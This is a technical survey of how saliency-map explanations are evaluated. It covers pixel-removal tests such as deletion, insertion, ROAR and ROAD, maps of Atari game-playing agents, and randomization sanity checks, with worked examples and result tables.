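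Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into two scores that are now standard, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked, until the image is blank. Its score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

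The insertion score starts from a blurred image because, on a blank canvas, the sharp edges of an oval patch of restored pixels can make it look like a balloon to the classifier. The deletion score doesn't use blurring because a good classifier can fill in the details of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

In the example network, with black as the filler for both scores and y in place of the probability, the curves have only three points:

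| Order | y during deletion | Area | y during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ first | 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| x₁ first | 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5 |

Both scores are better when x₂ is ranked first, so the z⁺ map (1.33, 0.67), which ranks x₁ first, does badly. The gradient (0, 2) and the Shapley values (0.5, 1.5) get identical scores because the scores depend only on the order. The curves therefore can't be used to decide whether x₁ should get any credit.

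According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), on real images, maps that pick out the key regions sharply score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps, which also restore useful secondary information, score better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original.

The recovery test by Kapishnikov and colleagues is a variant of insertion. They plot the results as performance information curves, whose horizontal axis shows the amount of information in the image instead of the number of restored pixels. They chose this measure because a few pixels along a cat's outline can be more informative than the same number in a patch of fur. They estimate the amount of information by compressing the partly sharpened image and dividing its file size by that of the compressed original. The vertical axis shows either the classifier's accuracy or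 the class probability as a fraction of its original value.

Their controls give reason to be cautious about small differences. On ResNet-50, a plain edge map, which doesn't use the network, had an area of 0.552 under the accuracy curve, against 0.532 for the gradient. Under the probability curve, the gradient had the larger area, at 0.521 against 0.473 for the edge map. Gradient times input had an area of 0.315 under that curve, below the 0.445 for a random order.

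### Images with holes

The main weakness of these tests is that the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

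A steep deletion curve can therefore mean that a map found the pixels the network used, or that the holes left by removing pixels were especially disruptive. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that filled the holes by inpainting to avoid visible artefacts, still found that the curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples and reports that LRP and occlusion did not encounter them.

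The shape of the removed region can also affect a classifier's prediction. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, took a photograph of a bird for which a classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then searched for a mask that would make the classifier predict "frog". With this mask, the average probability of "frog" during insertion was about 0.71, although every visible pixel came from the bird photograph.

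They therefore propose testing the map for every label, including those to which the network gives a low probability. If f is the network's probability for a label on the full image and g is its average probability during insertion, a good method keeps g between αf and f/β, with α and β close to 1. The lower limit, called completeness, requires that g not fall far below f, and the upper limit, called soundness, requires that g not rise far above it. The frog mask fails on soundness, which ordinary insertion scores don't check.

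### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with the unfamiliar images by retraining. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They do this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels.

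One test of retraining after removal used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. The inputs were ranked in exactly the wrong order, with the useless ones first, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would have with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

On all three collections of photographs, the best-known methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random removal, and averaging with SmoothGrad didn't help. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random. These two appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*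 (2021) reported a similar difference between methods on the small images of CIFAR-10, where removing up to 70% of the pixels by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered image datasets, including those that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

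ROAR also tests a different network from the one the maps explain. If a classifier recognises horses only by a source tag, correct maps will mark the tag. But when ROAR removes the tag from every photograph, the new network can learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy stays high and the correct maps get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of the same information is gone, and they use several removal levels to look for such a point. Even so, ROAR measures whether the task requires the removed pixels, not whether the original network used them.

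### Hiding the holes

Retraining makes another problem worse, because the new network can learn to read the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, and the hole then shows which side it was on. They separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels:

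I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, in bits. C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels, and x′ is the image after the holes are filled. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels reveal nothing about the class, so the first term on the right is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the next term is 1. If the holes are still visible after filling, the mask adds nothing to what x′ already shows, so the last term is 0. The total is then 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy, so a perfect map gets the worst possible score. If the filler hides the holes completely, the last term is 1 and the total is correctly 0.

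Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), tries to make the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They found that they could then skip retraining the network without changing the results much, which saves up to 99% of the computation. The rankings of saliency methods also became more consistent. Earlier tests had often ranked the methods differently depending on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

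ROAD did not remove the influence of the mask's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Without blurring, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among methods.

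Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from its surroundings, but not a whole missing region. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when half of the image was removed as one randomly placed rectangle. This effect may partly explain VarGrad's success under ROAR, and it may help any map that covers objects in solid patches. A map can therefore score better because it looks like an object, even in a test that uses no annotations.

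### Deletion inside and outside the mask

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) combine pixel removal with object masks to study segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Their score is the network's average probability for the class inside the object's mask. They cover the highest-ranked 20% of pixels inside the mask with the average colour and measure the relative drop in the score. They then do the same with the highest-ranked 20% outside the mask, and count a large change in the score as leakage.

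On the SBD collection, covering the inside pixels chosen by a gradient method lowered the score by 22%, compared with 45% for a region-masking method. For the outside pixels, the average changes were 27% and 18% respectively, but results varied widely between runs. Region masking had an advantage because it builds its map by covering squares and measuring the same score. It came last on insertion, where the broadest gradient maps did best, and its maps changed more when the researchers slightly altered the image. A mixture of the two methods beat the gradient method on inside deletion in all 17 runs.

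The leakage measure is a questionable test of faithfulness. If covering pixels outside the object lowers the network's confidence, the network was using those pixels, so ranking them highly is correct. The measure also uses the top 20% of outside pixels however little credit the map gives them, so it doesn't show how much credit the background receives.

### Where removal and localization disagree

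Removal tests and localization tests often rank maps differently. Guided backpropagation nearly matched the best LRP mixture on ImageNet boxes but did worse than random under ROAR. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE along with their deletion and insertion scores. It averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gives the masked image. On ResNet-50, RISE beat Grad-CAM on deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677). In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, class activation maps, which are nearly the same as Grad-CAM on this network, beat RISE by 90.6% to 88.9%. The removal tests use different photographs from the pointing game, and they resemble RISE's own procedure, since both measure class probability on partly hidden images.

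In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. They average each map over the cells of a grid. Ranking the cells would normally block training, because a ranking changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation in which a cell can be partly removed. During training, they run the classifier at 16 stages of deletion and insertion and adjust the explainer to lower the area under the deletion curve and raise the area under the insertion curve.

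Good deletion and insertion scores are weak evidence for a method trained on them, so the researchers also tested the method with ROAD and ImageNet object masks. On ROAD, it did best of the four methods they compared. The table shows results for a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as patches. The other three methods also work by removing patches, and one of them, MDA, searches for the best patch order separately for each image.

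| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | IoU with object masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank | 0.147 | 0.565 | 0.667 |
| TIS | 0.170 | 0.609 | 0.586 |
| MDA | 0.197 | 0.594 | 0.702 |
| ViT-CX | 0.198 | 0.560 | 0.535 |

ViT-CX comes last in every column, and each of the other methods comes first in one. The order within a column also depends on the set-up. On a related transformer, TIS scored higher than MDA on insertion, 0.638 to 0.611, when Schinagl and colleagues averaged over black, grey and blurred starting images. With the image selection and blurring that MDA's developers use, MDA scored higher, 0.856 to 0.761.

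In this case, the match with object masks is weak evidence about the classifier. The explainer is built on DINOv3, a large vision network that learned about objects separately from the classifier. The cells used in training were at least 8 pixels wide, so the sharp outlines in the explainer's maps probably come largely from DINOv3.

The same researchers showed how this can mislead. They retrained a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on such images rose to 100%. The explainer, which they had trained on the original classifier, still marked ordinary features of the class. Its maps shifted to the circle only after they adjusted it to the new classifier for a few steps.

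## Maps of game-playing agents and the objects on screen, 2016–2026

A video game keeps the positions of its objects in memory, so researchers know which pixels belong to which object without drawing boxes by hand. They can also change a stored position, such as the ball's, and have the game redraw the screen. This is usually cleaner than editing a photograph, because the new picture is still one that the game could show.

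The networks in this research are agents, which learn from rewards which actions to take. Most of them play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick removed. An agent usually receives the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is in shades of grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

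### The value of the state and the value of the action

An agent's output is harder to explain than a class score because it can mix two quantities. A deep Q-network (DQN) gives each action a Q-value, which estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes that action and then plays on as usual:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state s, or how well the game is going. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, or how much better it is than the agent's usual play from that state. Lapuschkin and colleagues observed that the Q-values of a trained Breakout agent are usually close together, because the next move hardly matters while the ball is far from the paddle. The highest Q-value then consists almost entirely of V(s), so a saliency map of it mainly shows why the agent expects a good or bad result and may reveal little about why it moved the paddle left.

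Actor-critic agents, such as those trained with A3C, A2C or PPO, have one output (the actor) that gives preferences among actions and another (the critic) that estimates the value of the state, so researchers can draw a separate saliency map for each.

Early maps of agents were mostly Jacobian maps, which are gradient maps of an agent's outputs. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) traces them to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose network separately estimates the value of a state (V) and the advantage of each action (A). In the racing game Enduro, the gradient map for V highlighted the road, while the map for A lit up only when cars were directly ahead.

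### Covering parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found Jacobian maps hard to read and replaced the gradient with a blur. Their method softly blurs the current frame around one pixel (i, j) and measures how much the actor's outputs change:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one and π is the list of the actor's outputs before the softmax. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain without adding the edges that a grey square would. The method repeats the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred frames for an 80 by 80 picture. A second map uses the critic's output in the same way.

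The researchers tested the method on agents that could cheat. Extra pixels at the top of the screen encoded the move that an expert agent would make, and new agents learned to copy the expert. For control agents, the extra pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps differed clearly, and the cheating agents' maps marked the extra pixels. The method can therefore find a cue that an agent relies on heavily. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy. After they saw the maps, 58.1% did.

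Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, covered whole objects instead of small patches. A program finds the objects by comparing the frame with stored pictures of them, paints over one in the background colour and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action drops. According to *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an object is good for the agent if removing it lowers the Q-value and bad if removing it raises the Q-value, as a ghost close to Ms. Pac-Man would be. The maps match the objects perfectly because the program tests nothing else, so only the differences between objects are evidence about the network.

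Both methods can mark things that have no bearing on the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to avoid this. It first applies a softmax to the Q-values, which gives each action a share, and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when something is covered. It then compares the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The score combines the two:

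K = 1/(1 + D), and S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

S is high only if the chosen action's Q-value falls relative to those of the other actions and the other actions keep their relative order. In this example, a Breakout agent gives a Q-value of 10 to moving left, 10 to staying and 12 to moving right, so it moves right. The table applies the three formulas to invented results of covering three things, with Q-values in place of the actor's outputs in the blur formula.

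| Covered | New Q-values | Object masking | Blur formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 7, 7, 9 | 3 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Ball | 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| One brick | 12, 10, 12 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |

Covering the score display lowers all three Q-values equally, so the agent's choice does not change. Object masking and the blur formula still rank the display first, while SARFA gives it a score of zero. Covering the brick changes only the value of moving left. Puri and colleagues included the term K in SARFA to reduce the weight of such effects, but here it lowers the brick's score only from 0.48 to 0.45.

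The main tests of SARFA used chess, where the maps highlighted pieces instead of pixels and the agent was mostly the chess program Stockfish. Forty club-level players solved 56.7% of puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA maps, 40.8% with maps from the blur method's formula and 24.6% with maps from the object-masking formula. The paper's text describes the object-masking maps as marginally better than no map, which is inconsistent with these figures. Evidently, a map can make players worse at solving puzzles by highlighting pieces that are irrelevant to the move.

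Puri and colleagues also asked three stronger players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's ranking matched their choices well (AUC 0.92). This is another localization test, but with chess pieces instead of object outlines. It may be better evidence of faithfulness than most such tests, because each puzzle had only one correct move, and a program that finds it probably depends on much the same pieces as an expert. But SARFA works by removing pieces, so it can't mark an empty square, and chess moves often depend on a square being empty.

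LRP produces a map without covering parts of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues started from the highest Q-value and propagated it back through the network with the z⁺ rule. The z⁺ maps of image classifiers barely depend on the class, so those of agents may barely depend on the action and mainly reflect the value of the state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers a selective variant of LRP, in which a convolutional neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most. If three inputs contribute 5, 4 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, the z⁺ rule gives them 5, 4 and 1, while the selective variant gives them 10, 0 and 0. The selective map is sparser and easier to read, but it leaves out the second input, which contributed almost as much as the first.

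### Five methods on four games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Besides the blur method, SARFA and RISE, it tested occlusion, which slides a single-colour patch across the frame, and LIME, which hides many combinations of small regions and fits a simple model to the results.

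They scored the maps on faithfulness but did not compare them with objects. They used the insertion test, restoring 84 pixels at a time. To separate the two parts of an agent's output, they ran one test of how quickly the chosen action's Q-value recovered and another of how quickly its advantage recovered. The table gives the averages for 1,000 states of Ms. Pac-Man, with black or random pixels as the filler. Higher scores are better.

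| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black patch) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| LIME (Quickshift regions) | 2.49 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.44 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black filler, occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. SARFA also led on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, but a version of LIME did better in Breakout. SARFA's strength on the advantage fits its formula, which ignores changes that affect all actions alike. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the displayed score, but the other methods' maps regularly did. The displayed score helps a lot in estimating a state's value but little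 in choosing the next move, so both kinds of map could be accurate for the same frame.

The choice of filler mattered about as much as the choice of method. With random filler, only RISE beat a random order on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, and a random order beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. When Huber and colleagues changed the occlusion patch from black to grey, the occlusion method's Q-value result rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with random filler but fell to about the level of a random order with black filler. Each version of the test seems to favour methods that hide pixels in a similar way. The results also varied greatly between states, and the 3.08 in the table has a standard deviation of 3.2.

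A randomization test scrambles a network's learned weights layer by layer and checks whether the saliency map changes. In this test, the blur method's maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, although that layer decides the action. The method's formula adds up the changes in all outputs, so it doesn't distinguish a change in the agent's choice from a general disturbance. When Huber and colleagues replaced it with a formula that uses only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended much more on the output layer's weights.

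### Ball, paddle and tunnel

Saliency maps can also show how a network changes as it learns. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six Breakout agents and saved each one 200 times, once every 100,000 training updates. They gave all the saved networks the same 1,000 frames from a game played by a fully trained agent, and measured the relative relevance (share of the relevance divided by share of the area) of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel. The tunnel is a gap that skilled players open at the side of the brick wall so that the ball can pass through and destroy bricks from above.

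Relevance rose first on the ball and a few checkpoints later on the paddle, before the networks could play even moderately well. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise at about the 40th checkpoint and levelled off at about the 80th. All the networks were given the same frames, so the change must have come from their weights. In a network with one fewer layer between the convolutions and the output, the ball and paddle became relevant early, but the tunnel never did. This network returned the ball only three times out of four and didn't develop the tunnelling strategy.

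Gradient maps of the six agents differed from the LRP maps. They never highlighted the tunnel, and near the ball they were strongest in the area around it. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider the LRP maps clearer, partly because they align better with the objects. But the gradient measures sensitivity, and the agent's expected reward depends on the ball's position. A small change beside the ball resembles a small movement of the ball, so a correct sensitivity map could well be strong there.

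The relevance maps also helped explain why the agent got stuck in one game. It missed the ball while moving right, and the paddle came to rest half hidden at the edge of the screen. Relevance on the paddle dropped to almost zero. The agent kept choosing to move right, which changed nothing on the screen, and never pressed the button for a new ball. During training, occasional random actions had always ended such deadlocks.

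In Video Pinball, the agent scored above human level, but the maps showed no relevance on the flippers, the two levers that keep the ball in play and that any person would expect to matter. The agent steered the ball only by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. It first guided the ball through a passage four times, which earned an extra ball, while relevance fell on the icons that counted the passes. Relevance then moved from the icons to a passage on the other side, where the agent collected points indefinitely. These maps would score poorly on a localization test with the flippers as the target, but the agent's actions support them because it never used the flippers.

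### Claims from maps, and three tests

Researchers rarely tested their interpretations of saliency maps by experiment. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, spread over 11 papers. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. For two of these, they had changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted a formation of enemies, and the agent failed to clear it. Both agents seemed to have memorised their moves.

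Eight of the untested claims come from Greydanus and colleagues. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, and as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else. They inferred that the agent was using a fixed series of moves to exploit a predictable opponent. That may be true, but the method blurred only the current frame, and the agent's memory could have held the ball's position from earlier frames. They could have tested the inference directly by making the opponent less predictable.

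Atrey and colleagues tested three common interpretations of saliency maps in this way. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the game's state, and trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They made Jacobian, blur and object-masking maps for each test.

#### The tunnel

A bright area on the tunnel in a saliency map of Breakout suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The pattern of saliency around the tunnel did not persist after either change. When they slid the wall sideways in steps, the saliency on the tunnel increased as the tunnel moved right and decreased as it moved left.

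This refutes the idea that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. The original map may still have accurately reflected the network, which could have learned to aim at one part of the screen. In that case, people were wrong to read a general concept of tunnels into the map.

#### The displayed score

In Amidar, the score at the edge of the screen was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered only the score, either freezing it, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero from time to time, or replacing it with random numbers. They then compared the reward and the score's saliency with those in an unaltered game.

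All four changes affected the agent's reward, and the erratic scores did the most harm, but the saliency hardly changed. With object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so saliency accounted for at most 7.5% of the variation in reward. According to the paper's text, all but one of these correlations are insignificant, but in its results table only the lowest (for the frozen score) is insignificant. The correlations are weak either way, and they may be partly artificial. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, which can make the two move together.

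The test is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. Scrambling the displayed score made the agent play worse, so the agent depended on those pixels and the maps correctly marked them. But the maps marked the score just as strongly when the agent played well as when it played badly, so they couldn't show how the agent used it.

#### Enemies nearby

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player. They measured this over 1,000 frames and then tested it by moving salient enemies closer or farther away. With object-masking maps, the correlation between distance and saliency in ordinary play was positive for some of the five enemies and negative for others. After the enemies were moved, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039.

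The blur maps somewhat support the impression. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient for all five, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Moving the enemies removed most of the effect, leaving only one of the five correlations significant, at −0.126. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near may have raised the saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, but that researchers need other evidence to confirm an explanation. Their tests covered one type of agent and two games. Even so, three plausible interpretations of the maps failed, and most of the 46 published claims had no more support than these three had before testing.

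### Relevance per object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) first reduced the maps to a few numbers so that claims from them could be tested. For each of 50 fixed sets of frames, they calculated a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map and added up the relevance on each labelled object, then averaged the sums. They took the labels for moving objects from the game's memory. For LRP, they used the z⁺ rule above the first layer and left out the least relevant neurons of the last hidden layer, which together held at most a tenth of the relevance.

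They then compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, with ten agents for each and the same network design throughout. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts the range of possible rewards instead of their average. Early in training, all four shifted relevance from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their play improved noticeably. Later they diverged:

| Algorithm | Relevance on the bricks | Game score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
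|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | Almost complete failure |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | Almost complete failure |
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | Almost none |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | Almost none |

The recolouring test shows that the difference between the maps reflects a difference between the agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so the game scores would not have revealed this difference. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. However, the researchers did not recolour the ball or the paddle, so they did not test whether doing so would hurt A2C and PPO, whose maps suggest that they depend on those objects.

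DQN and QR-DQN learn from a store of past moves, the replay buffer, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the buffer leads agents to rely on particular brick patterns, so they ran a further experiment in which they varied its size. As the buffer grew from 100 to a million moves, the share of relevance on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. This is stronger evidence for the buffer's influence than the comparison of the four algorithms, which differ in many ways. However, the experiment used three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

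### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues also built two versions of Pong with a second ball, which looked the same but were scored differently. In one, only the first ball earned points. In the other, the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second ball. The maps showed more relevance on the first ball for agents in the first version and on the second ball for agents in the second.

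To test whether this affected play, the researchers ran trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, with 20 agents per version and 100 trials each. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more relevance. Even when the second ball was worthless to an agent, it still received some relevance, and the agent sometimes went for it. A person who expected a sensible agent to ignore that ball would have mistaken the relevance for noise.

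Agents trained with the colours of the two balls swapped showed the same pattern, so the relevance followed what each ball was worth rather than its brightness.

### Replication, and how far it answers the criticism

The main results also held when Beylier and colleagues replaced LRP with gradients, SmoothGrad or the blur method. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks under all four methods, and the preferred ball in Pong was the same, though the exact shares of saliency differed. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight for A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because it spreads saliency from the ball and the score display into the wall.

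In the custom Pong games, the three alternative methods put more than 60% of their total saliency on the background, while LRP put most of its total on the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for choosing LRP. This result makes LRP convenient for studying objects, but it doesn't show that the agents ignored the background. A rule that favours active neurons will favour bright sprites on a dark screen in any case.

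Beylier and colleagues address one important point in the criticism by Atrey and colleagues by changing the game and measuring what the agents did. They also ask simpler questions, such as whether an agent depends on how the bricks look, which recolouring can answer. They do not examine whether an agent aims at tunnels, and their method could hardly do so, because a tunnel is a gap between bricks and only the bricks have a label. The profiles also leave out frames in which objects overlap, such as when the ball touches the paddle. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that distances and speeds are hard to label, so the method still cannot test a claim like the one about nearby enemies in Amidar.

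Most of the evidence is about differences between agents, so it doesn't show that an agent with 60% of its relevance on the bricks and 20% on another object depends three times as much on the bricks. An object's size alone can change its share of the relevance. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's relevance was much higher even in an untrained network.

### Adding up or averaging

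Lapuschkin and colleagues divided an object's relevance by its area, and Beylier and colleagues did not. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all, with a ball of 4 pixels that gets 5% of the relevance and 700 pixels of brick that get 50%:

| | Ball | Bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the relevance | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the frame | 0.057% | 9.9% |
| Relevance per pixel | 1.25% | 0.071% |
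| Relative relevance | 88 | 5.0 |

The bricks score ten times as high as the ball when saliency is summed over each object's pixels, but the ball scores 17.5 times as high as the bricks when it is averaged per pixel. Using the same map, one researcher could therefore report that the agent attends mainly to the bricks and another that it attends mainly to the ball.

Summing the map's values over an object comes closer to measuring how much of the output comes from the object as a whole. Averaging them shows where the map is brightest, which is also what people notice and what the pointing game measures. The sum favours large objects, while the average can give small ones very high values, as it can in photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues also padded the ball and paddle by two pixels on each side. This turns a ball of 2 by 2 pixels into a region of 6 by 6, nine times as large, and lowers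 its average by a factor of up to nine.

Comparing the same object across agents avoids the problem. On the same frames, the ratio of 60% to 20% on the bricks is three whether or not both figures are divided by the bricks' area. The objection therefore doesn't affect the central finding of Beylier and colleagues. It also doesn't affect the order in which the ball and then the tunnel gained relevance in the six training runs, as long as one follows each object over time and doesn't compare relevance levels between objects.

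### Where human players look

An eye tracker can measure where a person looks, whereas using a box or a mask means assuming it. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) presents 117 hours of recordings from 20 Atari games, with 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. The players played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to think and raised their scores to or above known human records. According to *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020), which used the recordings, there were only four players, all novices who knew the games.

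The gaze recordings contain information useful for playing. Agents that learned by imitating the players scored 115% higher when they also had a model of the players' gaze. Gaze is therefore a better-justified target for a saliency map than a hand-drawn object outline, at least when the question is what a person needs to see.

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compares human gaze with saliency maps of PPO agents, made by covering parts of the frame. It measures their similarity by correlation and Kullback-Leibler divergence. According to a summary by Beylier and colleagues, the maps became more like human gaze during training, and greater similarity was associated with better play.

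This is evidence that people and successful agents often need the same parts of the screen, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. Similarity and skill both grow during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Gaze and saliency also measure different things. A person sees sharply only within about two degrees, which at the players' distance of 79 cm covers less than 3 cm of a screen 65 cm wide. The player therefore has to choose where to look, but can still follow the rest with peripheral vision. An agent receives every pixel equally sharply, so it doesn't have to choose. An agent can also play well in a way no person would, as the Pinball agent did. That agent scores above human level, but a faithful map of it would be a poor match for the gaze of a player who uses the flippers.

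## The edge-detector objection and the randomization tests, 2018–2024

An edge detector is a simple image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no training and no neural network, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares the two on three photographs and finds that maps from guided backpropagation and its variants look most like the edge detector's output. Blacking out everything in a photograph except the edges also barely changed how these maps looked.

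Because objects have outlines, a viewer can't tell by looking whether a map reflects the network or only the edges in the image. The paper therefore proposes changing the network to see whether the map changes too.

### Scrambling weights and labels

In cascading randomization, the researchers replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on until no learned weights remain. After each step, they compute a new map of the same image and compare it with the original map. In single-layer randomization, they randomize one layer and leave the others unchanged. Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 steps.

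In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising the images, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Their saliency maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

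The researchers measured similarity in four ways:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation of magnitudes | The order of the pixels by strength, ignoring signs |
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | Average, contrast and pattern within small windows |
| HOG correlation | The directions of edges within larger blocks |

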